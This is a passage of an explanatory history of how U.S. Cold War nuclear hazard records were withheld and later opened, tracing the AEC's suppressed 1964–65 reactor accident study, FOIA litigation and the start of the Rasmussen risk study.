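# Declassification as late independent review of Cold War hazards

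## How Cold War hazard records were closed to outside reviewers

During the Cold War, the agencies in charge of the United States' large nuclear program kept detailed records of its hazards, including studies of reactor accidents, measurements of radioactive releases and reports of experiments on people. Outsiders could read little of this at the time. Many of the records became public years or decades later, some through declassification, an official decision that information no longer needs to be secret, and others through lawsuits, congressional inquiries and requests from people who lived near the plants. Their release made independent review possible, meaning that people who neither ran the program nor depended on it could examine the evidence of its hazards. Such a review is late if it can begin only after officials have made the decisions it concerns.

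In January 1956 a consortium of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a permit to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The design was far more complex than the reactors engineers knew best. The AEC's panel of part-time outside experts warned the commissioners, in an internal report, that there was too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. As Walker and Wellock recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the governor of Michigan, G. Mennen Williams, heard about the report from a senator and asked for a copy. The AEC refused because "it would be inappropriate to disclose the contents of internal documents." On August 2, 1956 the commissioners, who had the panel's report, voted three to one to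 grant a conditional construction permit.

The AEC's stated reason had nothing to do with military secrecy. A good deal of what follows turns on that.

### The AEC's double role and the Joint Committee

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the atomic bomb program from the Army. Five civilian commissioners ran it, and the government held a monopoly on the technology. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and left the AEC to continue the weapons program, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock, writing as historians at the agency that later inherited reactor regulation, judge that these jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency.

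They do not claim that the AEC ignored safety. Its staff wrote rules that reflected the best science available, and it admitted in public that accidents could happen. The trouble was more that building reactors seemed urgent, because an unbuilt reactor was a visible failure, while open safety questions could always wait for more research. When Commissioner Harold Vance voted for the Detroit permit, he said that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one before the applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but that holding out for assurance might delay a very important program. The AEC's double role also affected the records, because the agency that recorded hazards and decided who could read about them was also promoting the reactor program.

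For three decades, nearly everything Congress could learn about nuclear hazards from inside the program passed through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had 18 members drawn from both houses. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of the committee as a possible model for intelligence oversight, it had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and could see secret nuclear data that no other committee could. It guarded that data closely and deliberated mostly in secret.

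That committee's independence as a reviewer is doubtful. It had access, and it could be combative. When the AEC offered it the Detroit report on condition that it keep the contents "administratively confidential," it refused. But its Democratic majority also wanted more reactors, sooner. In the same year as the Detroit quarrel, two of its members introduced a bill that would have made the AEC build six pilot plants. Although the committee did not run the program, it had a large stake in the program's growth. Congress abolished the committee by law (U.S. Congress, 1977). By then the AEC was gone too, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over its reactor regulation. The AEC's other work went to an interim energy agency in January 1975 and then to the Department of Energy in October 1977, which inherited the weapons plants and their files.

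### Information that is secret from its creation

Most government information becomes secret only when an official judges that it meets the criteria in a presidential executive order and classifies it. Nuclear information is secret by default, without such a decision. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels bombs and reactors), and on using that material to produce power.

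Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, singles out two features of Restricted Data. Information that fits the definition is "born classified" without anyone acting to classify it, and the government can only remove information from the category. The information also need not belong to the government, so a private firm or a university laboratory can produce Restricted Data without any official being involved. An early draft of the law tried to leave basic science free and control only the related technology, but its drafters could not find a workable line between the two, and Congress controlled both.

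The 1946 definition's reference to power production matters most for the study of accidents because, read literally, it covered almost any analysis of how a power reactor might fail. The 1954 act relaxed the restrictions, largely because companies needed access to secret information to build reactors. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* chapter requires the AEC and its successors to review the remaining Restricted Data continuously and to declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security."

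That duty is hard to carry out because a cleared person who understands the physics has to read the pages. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the presidential panel that examined Cold War radiation experiments in 1994 and 1995, found in its *ACHRE Report* (1995) that information "born secret" often stayed secret in practice.

### Three ways a record stays closed

Formal classification accounts for fewer of the closed records than one might expect. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found very few cases after about 1950 in which agencies had classified the existence of radiation research on human subjects, though agencies still kept much of this research from the public. At midcentury, officials told participants in discussions of defense-related medical research that the information was not classified but that they should keep it from the press anyway.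 When officials did classify records, they were not always protecting defense information. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quoted a 1947 AEC memo that ordered secrecy for papers on human experiments that might hurt public opinion or bring lawsuits. Whatever the motive, a classified record stays classified until someone with the authority to declassify it does so.

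Other records were not classified, but the agencies holding them kept them from outsiders. These included the Detroit safety report, at least while the permit was pending, and the WASH-740 update, the AEC's 1964–65 revision of its study of the worst reactor accidents. Declassification does not open such records. Outside reviewers can see them only if the agency consents or a legal right overrides its refusal.

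Some records were available to outsiders who knew to ask for them. In the 1940s, doctors working with the bomb program injected hospital patients with plutonium, and a report on the results became the basis for widely used plutonium safety procedures. The public could not get that report until 1971, when officials downgraded it to "Official Use Only." The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments explains that this label allowed the government to disclose the report but made disclosure unlikely unless somebody specifically requested it. Outsiders therefore had to know the report existed, which they could have learned from an index, a footnote or a retired employee.

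Publishing information about a hazard does not always make the public aware of it. In October 1986, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described Department of Energy documents on radiation experiments with human subjects. Researchers had also reported many such experiments in medical journals when they took place. Yet most citizens were startled when newspapers took up the subject in late 1993, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The committee pointed out that the government can publish information in a form too obscure or too costly for most people to use.

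These remedies are not interchangeable. Cataloguing a classified file, for example, does not open it to reviewers. A single record can also be withheld on two grounds. In 1971 Congresswoman Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues sued for papers that officials had prepared for President Nixon on a planned underground nuclear test at Amchitka Island, Alaska. The U.S. Supreme Court counted ten documents, one of which, an environmental impact statement, was already public. The government withheld six as classified and three, which it conceded were unclassified, as internal advice. It also claimed that the six classified papers were internal advice, so declassifying them would not by itself have released them.

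### The Freedom of Information Act

Mink and her colleagues sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966 and which took effect on July 4, 1967. The older disclosure law promised official records only to "persons properly and directly concerned" and exempted anything that required secrecy in the public interest. It gave refused applicants no remedy, so Governor Williams had nowhere to take his complaint in 1956. FOIA extended the right to records to any person and allowed courts to enforce it.

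A request now proceeds as follows, under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title:

1. The requester describes the records well enough for the agency to find them. No reason is necessary.
2. The agency searches, and has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply. It can take ten more in unusual circumstances, such as a search through distant field offices, and longer still for requests it cannot process in that time.
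3. If the agency refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days.
4. If the appeal fails, or if the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh, may read the disputed records in private, and must put the burden of justifying secrecy on the agency.

Nine exemptions limit the right of access under the Freedom of Information Act. They allow agencies to withhold records but do not require it, though other laws may forbid release (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Four matter for hazard records, including Exemptions 1, 3 and 4. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order for national defense or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, such as Restricted Data under the Atomic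 Energy Act. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Historical FOIA Litigation* (Mulvey and Holzerland) summarizes the Supreme Court's 2019 test, under which information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of confidentiality. A company's habit of secrecy therefore strengthens its claim, even when the information concerns a danger to its neighbors.

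Exemption 5 protects internal memos and letters that a party suing the agency could not obtain, including drafts and advice that precede a decision. There is a serious argument for it: officials who expect their doubts to be made public may stop writing them down, and then no reviewer, early or late, will find them. But the exemption very often covers frank warnings about hazards. Had FOIA existed in 1956, the AEC could probably have used Exemption 5 to withhold the opinions in the Detroit report. Congress has since ended the protection for deliberations in records that were at least 25 years old when requested.

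Mink's case exposed a weakness in Exemption 1. In January 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that once the government had shown that the six papers had been classified, the trial judge had no power to examine them or to separate secret passages from harmless ones. Justice Stewart, who agreed with the result, wrote that Congress had left no way to question a secrecy stamp, "however cynical, myopic, or even corrupt" the decision behind it. For the three unclassified papers, the Court held that purely factual material in an internal memo should generally be available if it could be separated from the advice, and it sent that part of the case back. A win would have come too late to inform the debate over the test, which the government's counsel had told the Court in November 1972 was "now completed."

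Congress set out to overrule the decision, and the House passed its bill by 383 votes to 8 in March 1974. The Senate committee's version would have required judges to accept an agency head's word unless the secrecy lacked "a reasonable basis." Senator Edmund Muskie moved to strike that clause. According to a memorandum he placed in the Congressional Record's *Freedom of Information Act Amendment No. 1356* (1974), the judge has to be free to read classified papers because the people requesting them cannot argue about contents they have never seen. The government was still treating Civil War codes as classified, according to the same memorandum.

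The amendments became law on November 21, 1974 without the clause. The Justice Department's *Summary of Principal Changes in Freedom of Information Act* lists private inspection by judges and a revised Exemption 1, under which information must in fact be properly classified, not just stamped. Agencies also had to meet deadlines and release whatever parts of a record they could reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester who won in court could recover legal fees.

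FOIA applies to executive agencies, so it never covered the files of the Joint Committee, and it covers a contractor's papers only in limited circumstances. It also does little to help outsiders find records they do not know exist. Agencies must index their rulings, policies, staff manuals and frequently requested records, but a technical report from a weapons plant ordinarily falls into none of these groups, and a requester cannot describe a document without some hint that it exists.

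### How long the records stayed closed, and what a review could still correct

Some records were opened in stages, so their "year of opening" depends on which release is counted. One example is the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive material into the air at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, dates the test to December 1949. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments traces the first public knowledge of it to 19,000 pages that the Department of Energy released in February 1986. According to WISE, an antinuclear information service, most of the report on the test was released in 1989 after a Freedom of Information Act request, and the Air Force declassified further sections in 1991. The table uses the first substantial opening in each case. The Hanford particle report in the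 table is an internal document from March 1948, which estimated that two plants were emitting billions of radioactive particles a month. The Harvard Crimson's *US failed to reveal radiation hazards* (1989) reported that a Senate committee had uncovered it.

| Event or record | Date | Opened | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 update | 1964–65 | 1973 | 8 |
| Plutonium injections | 1940s | 1971 | more than 20 |
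| Green Run | December 1949 | February 1986 | 36 |
| Hanford particle report | March 1948 | 1989 | 41 |
| Other planned releases listed by GAO | late 1940s to early 1950s | 1993 | about 40 to 45 |
| AEC memo on lawsuits and public opinion | 1947 | December 1994 | 47 |

These cases were eventually opened, and they provide no evidence about records that are still closed or no longer exist. All but the last row predate or fall outside the larger disclosures that the Department of Energy began in 1993.

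How much such delays matter depends on whether the review is meant to correct the factual record, future decisions, harm to people, or the rules.

Delay does little damage to the factual record of what an agency did and what it knew at the time, provided that the documents survive and somebody can find them. It does more damage to later decisions. A study of reactor accidents is most useful to people who are deciding whether and where to build reactors, and the AEC kept licensing them throughout the eight years its study stayed in the files. Delay is worse still for people who were harmed, because they may die before they can receive a remedy. A Hanford worker who was 30 at the time of the Green Run was 66 when the first documents about it came out.

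The disputes of 1956 and 1971 are somewhat encouraging about the laws and procedures that govern secrecy, licensing and experiments, because Congress changed the law after each one. Neither challenge succeeded at the time. Members of the Joint Committee knew of the Detroit warning before the AEC granted the permit, and Mink asked for the Amchitka papers before the test, but the permit and the test both went ahead. In 1957 Congress required the AEC to publish its expert panel's reports on license applications and to hold public hearings on every reactor, and in 1974 it let judges review whether records were properly classified.

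## The 1964-65 reactor accident study and the decision to withhold it

In 1957, the year Congress first required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to publish its expert panel's reports on new reactors, the AEC also published an estimate of the harm a reactor accident could do. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) considered a typical power reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran for the AEC, made the calculations. In their worst case, a large amount of radioactivity escaped under very unfavorable conditions and caused up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage outside the plant.

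Walker's *Dilemma over Disasters*, a chapter of *Containing the Atom* (1992), calls uncertainty the most prominent theme of the 1957 study. The Brookhaven scientists thought a catastrophe very unlikely, but reactors had not run for long enough to show how unlikely. Their educated guess was between one chance in 100,000 and one in a billion per year for each reactor. Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a Nuclear Regulatory Commission booklet on a later risk study, reports that some experts the scientists consulted refused to give any figure because they feared it would suggest that one could be calculated.

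The Joint Committee had asked for the study because Congress was considering an accident liability law. Manufacturers and utilities had told Congress that they could not rule out an accident whose costs would far exceed what private insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers were offering. James Ramey, then the committee's staff director, had suggested the $500 million, which Walker calls a rather arbitrary figure. Together, the two sums equaled 8 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, and victims would have to appeal to Congress for anything more. The AEC could offer this protection only to plants it licensed before August 1967.

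### Why Congress asked for an update

In 1963 a New Jersey utility asked whether the law would cover its planned Oyster Creek plant, which would have a construction permit by the deadline but probably no operating license. The AEC proposed a short amendment to settle the point. Coal companies and their allies, who had begun a campaign against federal support for nuclear power, took the opportunity to ask why taxpayers should insure an industry that called itself safe. At a 1964 hearing on the amendment, Representative Chet Holifield, who had lingering doubts about the law, asked Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, whether the agency would update the Brookhaven study before it sought an extension, and Ramey said it would.

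About two months earlier, according to Bartel, Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned the committee in testimony that there was not enough new research to produce a different result. An update would have to apply the old methods to larger reactors, so its figures might well be worse.

Brookhaven agreed in July 1964 to try to finish the study within three months. Kenneth Downes, who had directed the 1957 study, led a group of ten scientists. Clifford Beck, a physicist and the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of AEC officials. At its first meeting, on August 5, the committee agreed to aim for "a maximum degree of objectivity" and to avoid both too much pessimism, which might turn the public against nuclear power, and too much optimism, which might look like a whitewash. Some members expected that seven more years of experience and better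 safety equipment would lower the figures.

### What Brookhaven assumed and what it found

Downes defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false." On December 16, 1964 he described the model to the steering committee. It assumed a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, five to ten times the output of the 1957 reactor and nearly twice that of Connecticut Yankee, one of the largest plants then in progress. The accident went as follows:

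1. The core melts and drops to the bottom of the pressure vessel, the heavy container around it.
2. The temperature there rises above 800 degrees Celsius within three hours.
3. The engineered safeguards, the equipment that should limit the damage, fail to work.
4. A large hole opens in the containment, the structure that should keep radioactivity inside the plant.

Brookhaven's scientists declined to estimate how likely this sequence was because they lacked the expertise and the data. They also assumed no benefit from newer safety equipment. When AEC officials pointed to recent experiments and improvements, Downes replied that their benefits were unproven or insignificant, or that the equipment might be defective. He wanted to know what would happen if the containment failed, because if it worked as designed, radioactivity would not escape and there would be no public disaster to study.

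| | 1957 study | 1964–65 update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor size (electrical megawatts) | 100 to 200 | 1,000 |
| Deaths | up to 3,400 | up to 45,000 |
| Injuries | up to 43,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Property damage | up to $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Contaminated area (square miles) | up to 150,000 | about 4,000 to 39,000 |

The update's casualty figures are less well supported than its damage figure. The figure of 45,000 deaths was an early estimate, and Brookhaven soon decided to leave out deaths and injuries because the numbers were so doubtful and would certainly provoke an emotional reaction. The injury figure comes from the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, which attributes both casualty figures to an "updated 1965 issue" of the report, although the AEC never issued one.

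Downes also told the committee that an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania, about 46,000 square miles. That is slightly above the top of the range in the table, which comes from Brookhaven's detailed estimates, but well below the 150,000 square miles that WISE gives for the 1957 study. The two studies may have counted different levels of contamination, so comparing the areas does not show whether the expected harm had grown.

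At the December meeting, Brookhaven's experts indicated that the worst case would be 40 to 100 times worse than in 1957, but in the figures above, deaths rise about 13-fold and property damage only 2.4-fold. This discrepancy is harder to explain than the previous one. The experts may have used another measure or revised their calculations afterwards.

### Rival estimates of the probability

AEC officials hoped that a very low probability of catastrophe would make the damage estimates less alarming. Beck therefore hired the Planning Research Corporation, a firm already working for the AEC on ways to estimate the likelihood of accidents in other projects. Its analysts had data from 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year.

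A standard calculation gives the same figure. What follows is a reconstruction, and the firm may have reached its result differently. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in every reactor-year and that none occurred in the 1,500 years on record. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^1,500, which is very close to e^(−1,500*p*). Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

*p* = ln(20) / 1,500 ≈ 3 / 1,500 = 1 / 500.

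If the true chance were higher than one in 500, a clean record this long would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

This is a ceiling, and the firm's analysts believed the true chance was far below it. But their data could not exclude a rate of one in 500. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year, as Wellock (2021) points out in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. By the same arithmetic, bringing the ceiling down to one in a million would take about three million years of combined reactor operation without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

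A second estimate drew on expert judgment, some failure data and diagrams of how a reactor's systems fit together. It put the chance between one in 100 million (10^-8) and one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) per reactor-year.

| Estimate | Chance per reactor-year | Accidents among 1,000 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' guess, 1957 | 10^-5 to 10^-9 | one in 100 years to one in a million years |
| Ceiling from operating record | at most 1 in 500 | at most two a year |
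| Judgment and system diagrams | 10^-8 to 10^-16 | one in 100,000 years to one in 10 trillion years |

The regulatory staff concluded that these estimates were useless. Wellock notes that even at 10^-8, a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident. At 10^-16, the wait for an accident would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

Numbers this small can arise when analysts multiply the failure rates of several safeguards as if each failed independently. In an invented example, if each of four safeguards fails once in 10,000 times, the chance that all four fail together is 10^-16. But if a single maintenance error that occurs once in 10,000 times can disable all four, the chance is 10^-4, a trillion times greater. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to Bartel, the AEC understood at the time that uncertainty about such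 failures could account for the large error in its estimates.

In his draft on probability, Beck wrote that the data were too limited for a reliable figure, though he thought the danger had fallen since 1957 and cited a judgment that it might be as low as one in a billion. He also recorded hundreds of minor incidents over the previous seven years. Several involved cracked or corroded parts, including pressure vessels and control rods, and might have led to a serious accident.

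### The Price-Anderson dilemma

The AEC now had a large damage estimate but no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was. Stanley Szawlewicz, a research official in the division that promoted civilian reactors, expected opponents of new plants to quote the worst case and ignore any statement about how unlikely it was. Local campaigns had recently challenged proposed plants in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California, and the coal lobby was looking for arguments against nuclear power. Szawlewicz wanted Brookhaven to study a less extreme accident. William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, complained that Brookhaven had left out his group's experiments, which he thought would significantly reduce the projected consequences.

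Studying a milder accident would have created a different problem for the AEC. If Brookhaven had assumed that the containment held, it would probably have found so little harm beyond the plant's boundary that Congress might have seen no need to renew Price-Anderson. The industry insisted that it could not do without the law. The AEC therefore needed the study to describe an accident severe enough to justify government insurance, but it did not want the public to dwell on how severe that accident would be.

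David Okrent, who represented the AEC's panel of outside experts on the steering committee, remarked that his colleagues "secretly hope some other group will supply optimistic probabilities." Beck agreed with him that the committee could not ignore results just because they were unpleasant. At the December 16 meeting, however, Beck proposed making them less conspicuous by having Brookhaven write two reports. The first, of 15 to 20 pages, would describe the consequences as worse than those estimated in 1957, without specifying how much worse. The second would present the data and calculations several months later, without connecting them to liability. Beck expected the first report to be enough to get the law extended.

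He denied that he wanted to hide anything, and under his plan outsiders would eventually have received the numbers, though possibly only after Congress had voted. That would have delayed their review by months, but it was ultimately delayed by eight years.

In January 1965 Brookhaven scientists finished a draft of the first report, which contained no damage figures. They wrote that they had found no reason to expect less damage than was estimated in 1957 and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater." Walker calls this so understated that it was misleading, since the same scientists were planning to include a damage estimate of $17 billion in the second report.

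### The industry's private review

Beck then sent the drafts on probability and consequences to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. He wanted to know whether Brookhaven had overlooked important data and whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or in summary. Brookhaven and AEC officials also hoped the industry's experts would supply something to soften the findings. These reviewers were outside the AEC and knew the technology well, but they were not independent, because their businesses depended on the program.

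The committee questioned the assumptions at length. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said no, explaining that his group thought the results showed that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards." The committee suggested reducing the study to a few phrases about consequences "considerably worse" than those estimated in 1957. Beck thought this impossible because too many people knew how much work Brookhaven had done.

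Vann later wrote to Beck that the report would serve no purpose if its assumptions were so unrealistic that the results became meaningless. This was a reasonable objection to using the worst case as a forecast, but a weaker one to using it to set a limit on liability, because legislators setting one need some idea of how large a loss could be. Vann proposed that other experts reassess the drafts while the AEC sent the Joint Committee a brief statement. Many delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting that February went further and urged the AEC to abandon the study.

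Beck briefed the commissioners on March 17. Nobody had told them how the work was going, and they were inclined to follow Vann's suggestion and send a short letter. John Palfrey, a law professor who had joined the Commission in 1962, then changed his mind, and on March 25 he told his colleagues that their positions were inconsistent. They were considering reactors in cities, which assumed reliable safeguards, while asking Congress to keep insuring the industry. In effect, he argued, they were telling the public that the risk was small enough for large populations to bear, "but not small enough for the reactor manufacturers or operators to assume." He also argued that withholding the Brookhaven reports would make the AEC "look still worse."

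By April 21 the commissioners were weighing a "Short Form," made up of two letters, against a "Long Form" with the full text of Beck's and Brookhaven's drafts. Neither contained the damage figures, and the commissioners chose something shorter than both.

### The letter of June 18, 1965

AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg discussed the reply with Holifield and showed him a draft. After Holifield endorsed it, Seaborg sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter on June 18. He wrote that major accidents were "still more remote" than in 1957, that the consequences could be "substantially more," and that both answers strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. Walker regards this as an accurate, if delicate, summary of the conclusions. But the claim that accidents were more remote rested on expert judgment, and the committee could not tell from the letter that the AEC's statistical analysis had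 not ruled out an accident rate of one in 500.

The AEC also tried to keep the drafts secret. Reporters for the trade journal *Nucleonics* had got Brookhaven scientists to admit that the study existed, but Ramey persuaded the editors to print nothing about it. The AEC had already reached an unwritten truce that spring with the coal lobby, the opponent it feared most. Coal representatives promised not to attack nuclear power on safety, and AEC officials promised not to attack coal plants for polluting the air. Walker found no clear evidence that the AEC made this bargain with the Brookhaven study in mind, but the bargain removed from the debate an opponent with the money and motive to demand the figures. At the June hearings on the law, coal's spokesmen mentioned the update once, in passing. The Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension in August, and Congress passed it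 by a large majority soon after.

David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay plant, was not party to any truce. He had learned of the study from a speech Palfrey gave to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964. In August 1965 he asked Palfrey for a copy and received Seaborg's letter. He wrote again, suggesting that Palfrey had not fully answered him. Palfrey, who in March had argued for publishing the study, acknowledged that the AEC had reviewed its earlier study and added that "no new report is in existence or contemplated."

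Palfrey's answer misled Pesonen, who wanted to know what had become of the work. One could defend the sentence because the AEC had stopped before producing a final report. Beck similarly told his steering committee that the update had not been completed. In October, Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of having abandoned or suppressed the study. The AEC responded to inquiries about the article by repeating Palfrey's answer. Pesonen could do little more, since Congress had not yet passed the Freedom of Information Act.

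### Whether science lost anything

Walker thinks the AEC did not deprive scientists and engineers of any vital insight by withholding the study. Brookhaven had used better computer analyses of how radioactivity escapes and spreads, but its main finding was that a large reactor whose safety systems all fail would do more harm than a small one, which engineers already knew. He criticizes the concealment much more harshly, calling it "inept as well as ill-advised." The AEC had consulted the industry while refusing to inform the public, and had misled people about a study that many of them already knew existed. In his judgment, the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulation.

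In *The cult of the atom*, Ford describes a cover-up across the AEC's whole reactor program. He and his colleagues at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC's safety record, filed hundreds of Freedom of Information Act requests. He charges that senior officials suppressed warning reports from their own experts and pressed the experts to keep quiet, while continuing to license ever larger plants and reassure the public.

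Walker's and Ford's accounts of the 1965 study agree more than they appear to. Walker documents the suppression and the misleading answers, and he shows officials pressing Brookhaven to adopt milder assumptions. But he also shows that Downes kept his assumptions, and that Brookhaven's scientists themselves chose to omit casualties and declined to estimate probabilities. The episode therefore supports Ford's charge of suppression better than it supports the idea that the AEC silenced its scientists. It cannot settle Ford's broader claims about other reports.

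Walker's conclusion about lost insight is persuasive for the damage estimates but less so for the drafts on probability. The one-in-500 ceiling and Beck's list of cracked and corroded parts bore on whether to put reactors near cities, and people outside the AEC had no other way to learn how little the operating record could prove. Legislators also lost relevant information, since the $560 million they renewed in 1965 would have covered about 3 percent of Brookhaven's $17 billion.

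Independent reviewers with the drafts in 1965 could have checked much of the study, though not the true probability of a catastrophe, because nobody had the data. Statisticians could have asked which reactors made up the 1,500 reactor-years, since the record mixed various types of plants, and how well it applied to a 1,000-megawatt plant, which nobody had yet built. Engineers could have checked the more reassuring estimates for common-cause failures. Chemists could have compared Oak Ridge's experiments with Brookhaven's assumptions about how much radioactivity would escape. Resolving that dispute between the two government laboratories might well have lowered the damage figures. Any careful reader could have asked why a worst case 40 to 100 times worse than the previous one produced only 2.4 times the property damage.

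The most useful question for outside reviewers to ask might have been what would make the hole in the containment. Brookhaven had assumed the hole without linking it to the melting core. In 1966, according to Wellock, experts reviewing two large plants in Illinois and New York recognized that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later recalled that until then engineers had counted on containment to hold in the radioactivity in every case. The drafts would have given outside reviewers a reason to look for the mechanism a year sooner, though they might not have found it.

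## What the study's release in 1973 changed

In the years after Pesonen's inquiry, the AEC turned down other opponents of nuclear power who asked for the 1965 drafts. In 1970 it received a request that was harder to dismiss, from Mike Gravel, Alaska's junior senator and a critic of the nuclear tests on Amchitka Island. The AEC refused him too, but according to Wellock it offered "an entirely new revision" of the 1957 study instead.

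Bartel quotes Wellock as calling this a time "before the age of FOIA." FOIA had already been in force for three years, but until Congress strengthened it in 1974, an agency could delay until a requester gave up, unless the requester was ready to sue.

The offer was a poor substitute for the drafts, since the AEC would choose the new study's assumptions and nobody had started it. Early in 1971 the AEC assigned its regulatory staff to estimate both the consequences and the probabilities of accidents, with a few people and about $200,000. The staff had dozens of license applications to handle and made no progress.

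The Joint Committee revived the study, largely to protect its own position. Other congressional committees had begun to challenge its control of nuclear policy on environmental grounds, and there were proposals to break up the AEC. In August 1971 Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the committee, advised it to request much the same study that the AEC had promised Gravel, and the committee did so in October.

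In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and the AEC then hired Rasmussen to lead the study. Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The AEC wanted an outsider because its credibility was suffering, but Rasmussen was only partly an outsider. He had worked for the AEC under contract, and it paid for his study and supplied some of his staff.

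### The threat of a lawsuit

The commissioners could not agree whether Rasmussen should estimate the harm an accident would do. James Ramey, who had promised Congress the earlier update, wanted convincing probabilities before anyone calculated deaths. The industry asked why anyone should study consequences if accidents were so unlikely. At first the commissioners gave way and described the project as a study of probabilities with an "exploration of implications."

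At a meeting in January 1973, Dixy Lee Ray, a biologist who had recently joined the Commission, pointed out that if Rasmussen left out consequences, somebody else could combine his probabilities with the damage figures from 1957. Ramey did not change his mind. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said.

Wellock writes that Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer who represented opponents of several nuclear plants, then threatened to sue for the 1965 update, and that the AEC's leaders concluded they had to release it. WISE instead attributes the release to a FOIA request by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

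Neither account cites a document from 1973 on this point. Wellock's article has no note for the passage about Cherry, and WISE relied on a book published in 2006. Cherry's threat was credible, since he represented the consumer advocate Ralph Nader against the AEC in *Nader v. Ray*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided in July 1973. The two accounts could also both be true. Anyone suing for the drafts would probably have relied on FOIA, which required a request before a lawsuit, so the scientists may have made the request that Cherry threatened to enforce. This is a guess, but in either account the AEC gave up the drafts under legal pressure from outsiders.

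The AEC's legal position had probably weakened since it refused Gravel. Its best defense for withholding the unclassified drafts was the exemption for internal advice. After the Supreme Court ruled in Mink's case in January 1973, that exemption offered little protection for purely factual material, and Brookhaven's calculations were arguably factual.

The AEC yielded to a threat, which also spared the requesters a long wait. In *Porter County Chap., Etc. v. United States Atom. En. Com'n*, a local conservation group filed a FOIA suit in October 1972, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana did not issue its findings until August 1974.

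### The decision of May 1973

The coming release undermined Ramey's position. Newspapers would soon print an estimate of 45,000 deaths whether or not Rasmussen studied consequences, and without that work the AEC would have no newer figure to set against it. R. E. Hollingsworth, the agency's general manager, already hoped that Rasmussen's report would "bury WASH-740." Wellock writes that the new report now "began to look more like a solution than a problem."

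At the end of May, Rasmussen gave the commissioners rough estimates. He put the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and the worst case, with 1,400 early deaths, at once in 10 billion years. Ramey agreed to let the full study proceed and left the Commission a month later.

Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then, and Wellock calls the estimate "more judgment than method." So the commissioners approved the study partly because they expected to like the answer. In September, almost a year before a draft was published, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that the older worst-case calculations were "far from reality" and that his report would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

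### What Rasmussen's team found

The new study was a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of each accident sequence. Its main tool was the fault tree, a diagram that Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the US missile program. To build one, an analyst starts with a failure and works backward through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

Bell's engineers illustrated the method with a household water heater. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails (A) and the gas also stays on, which happens if the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails. In symbols,

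F = A × (B + C + D).

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the relief valve fails once in 1,000 times, that each of the other parts fails once in 100 times, and that all the failures are independent. The chance that the tank bursts is then

0.001 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 0.00003,

or about three in 100,000.

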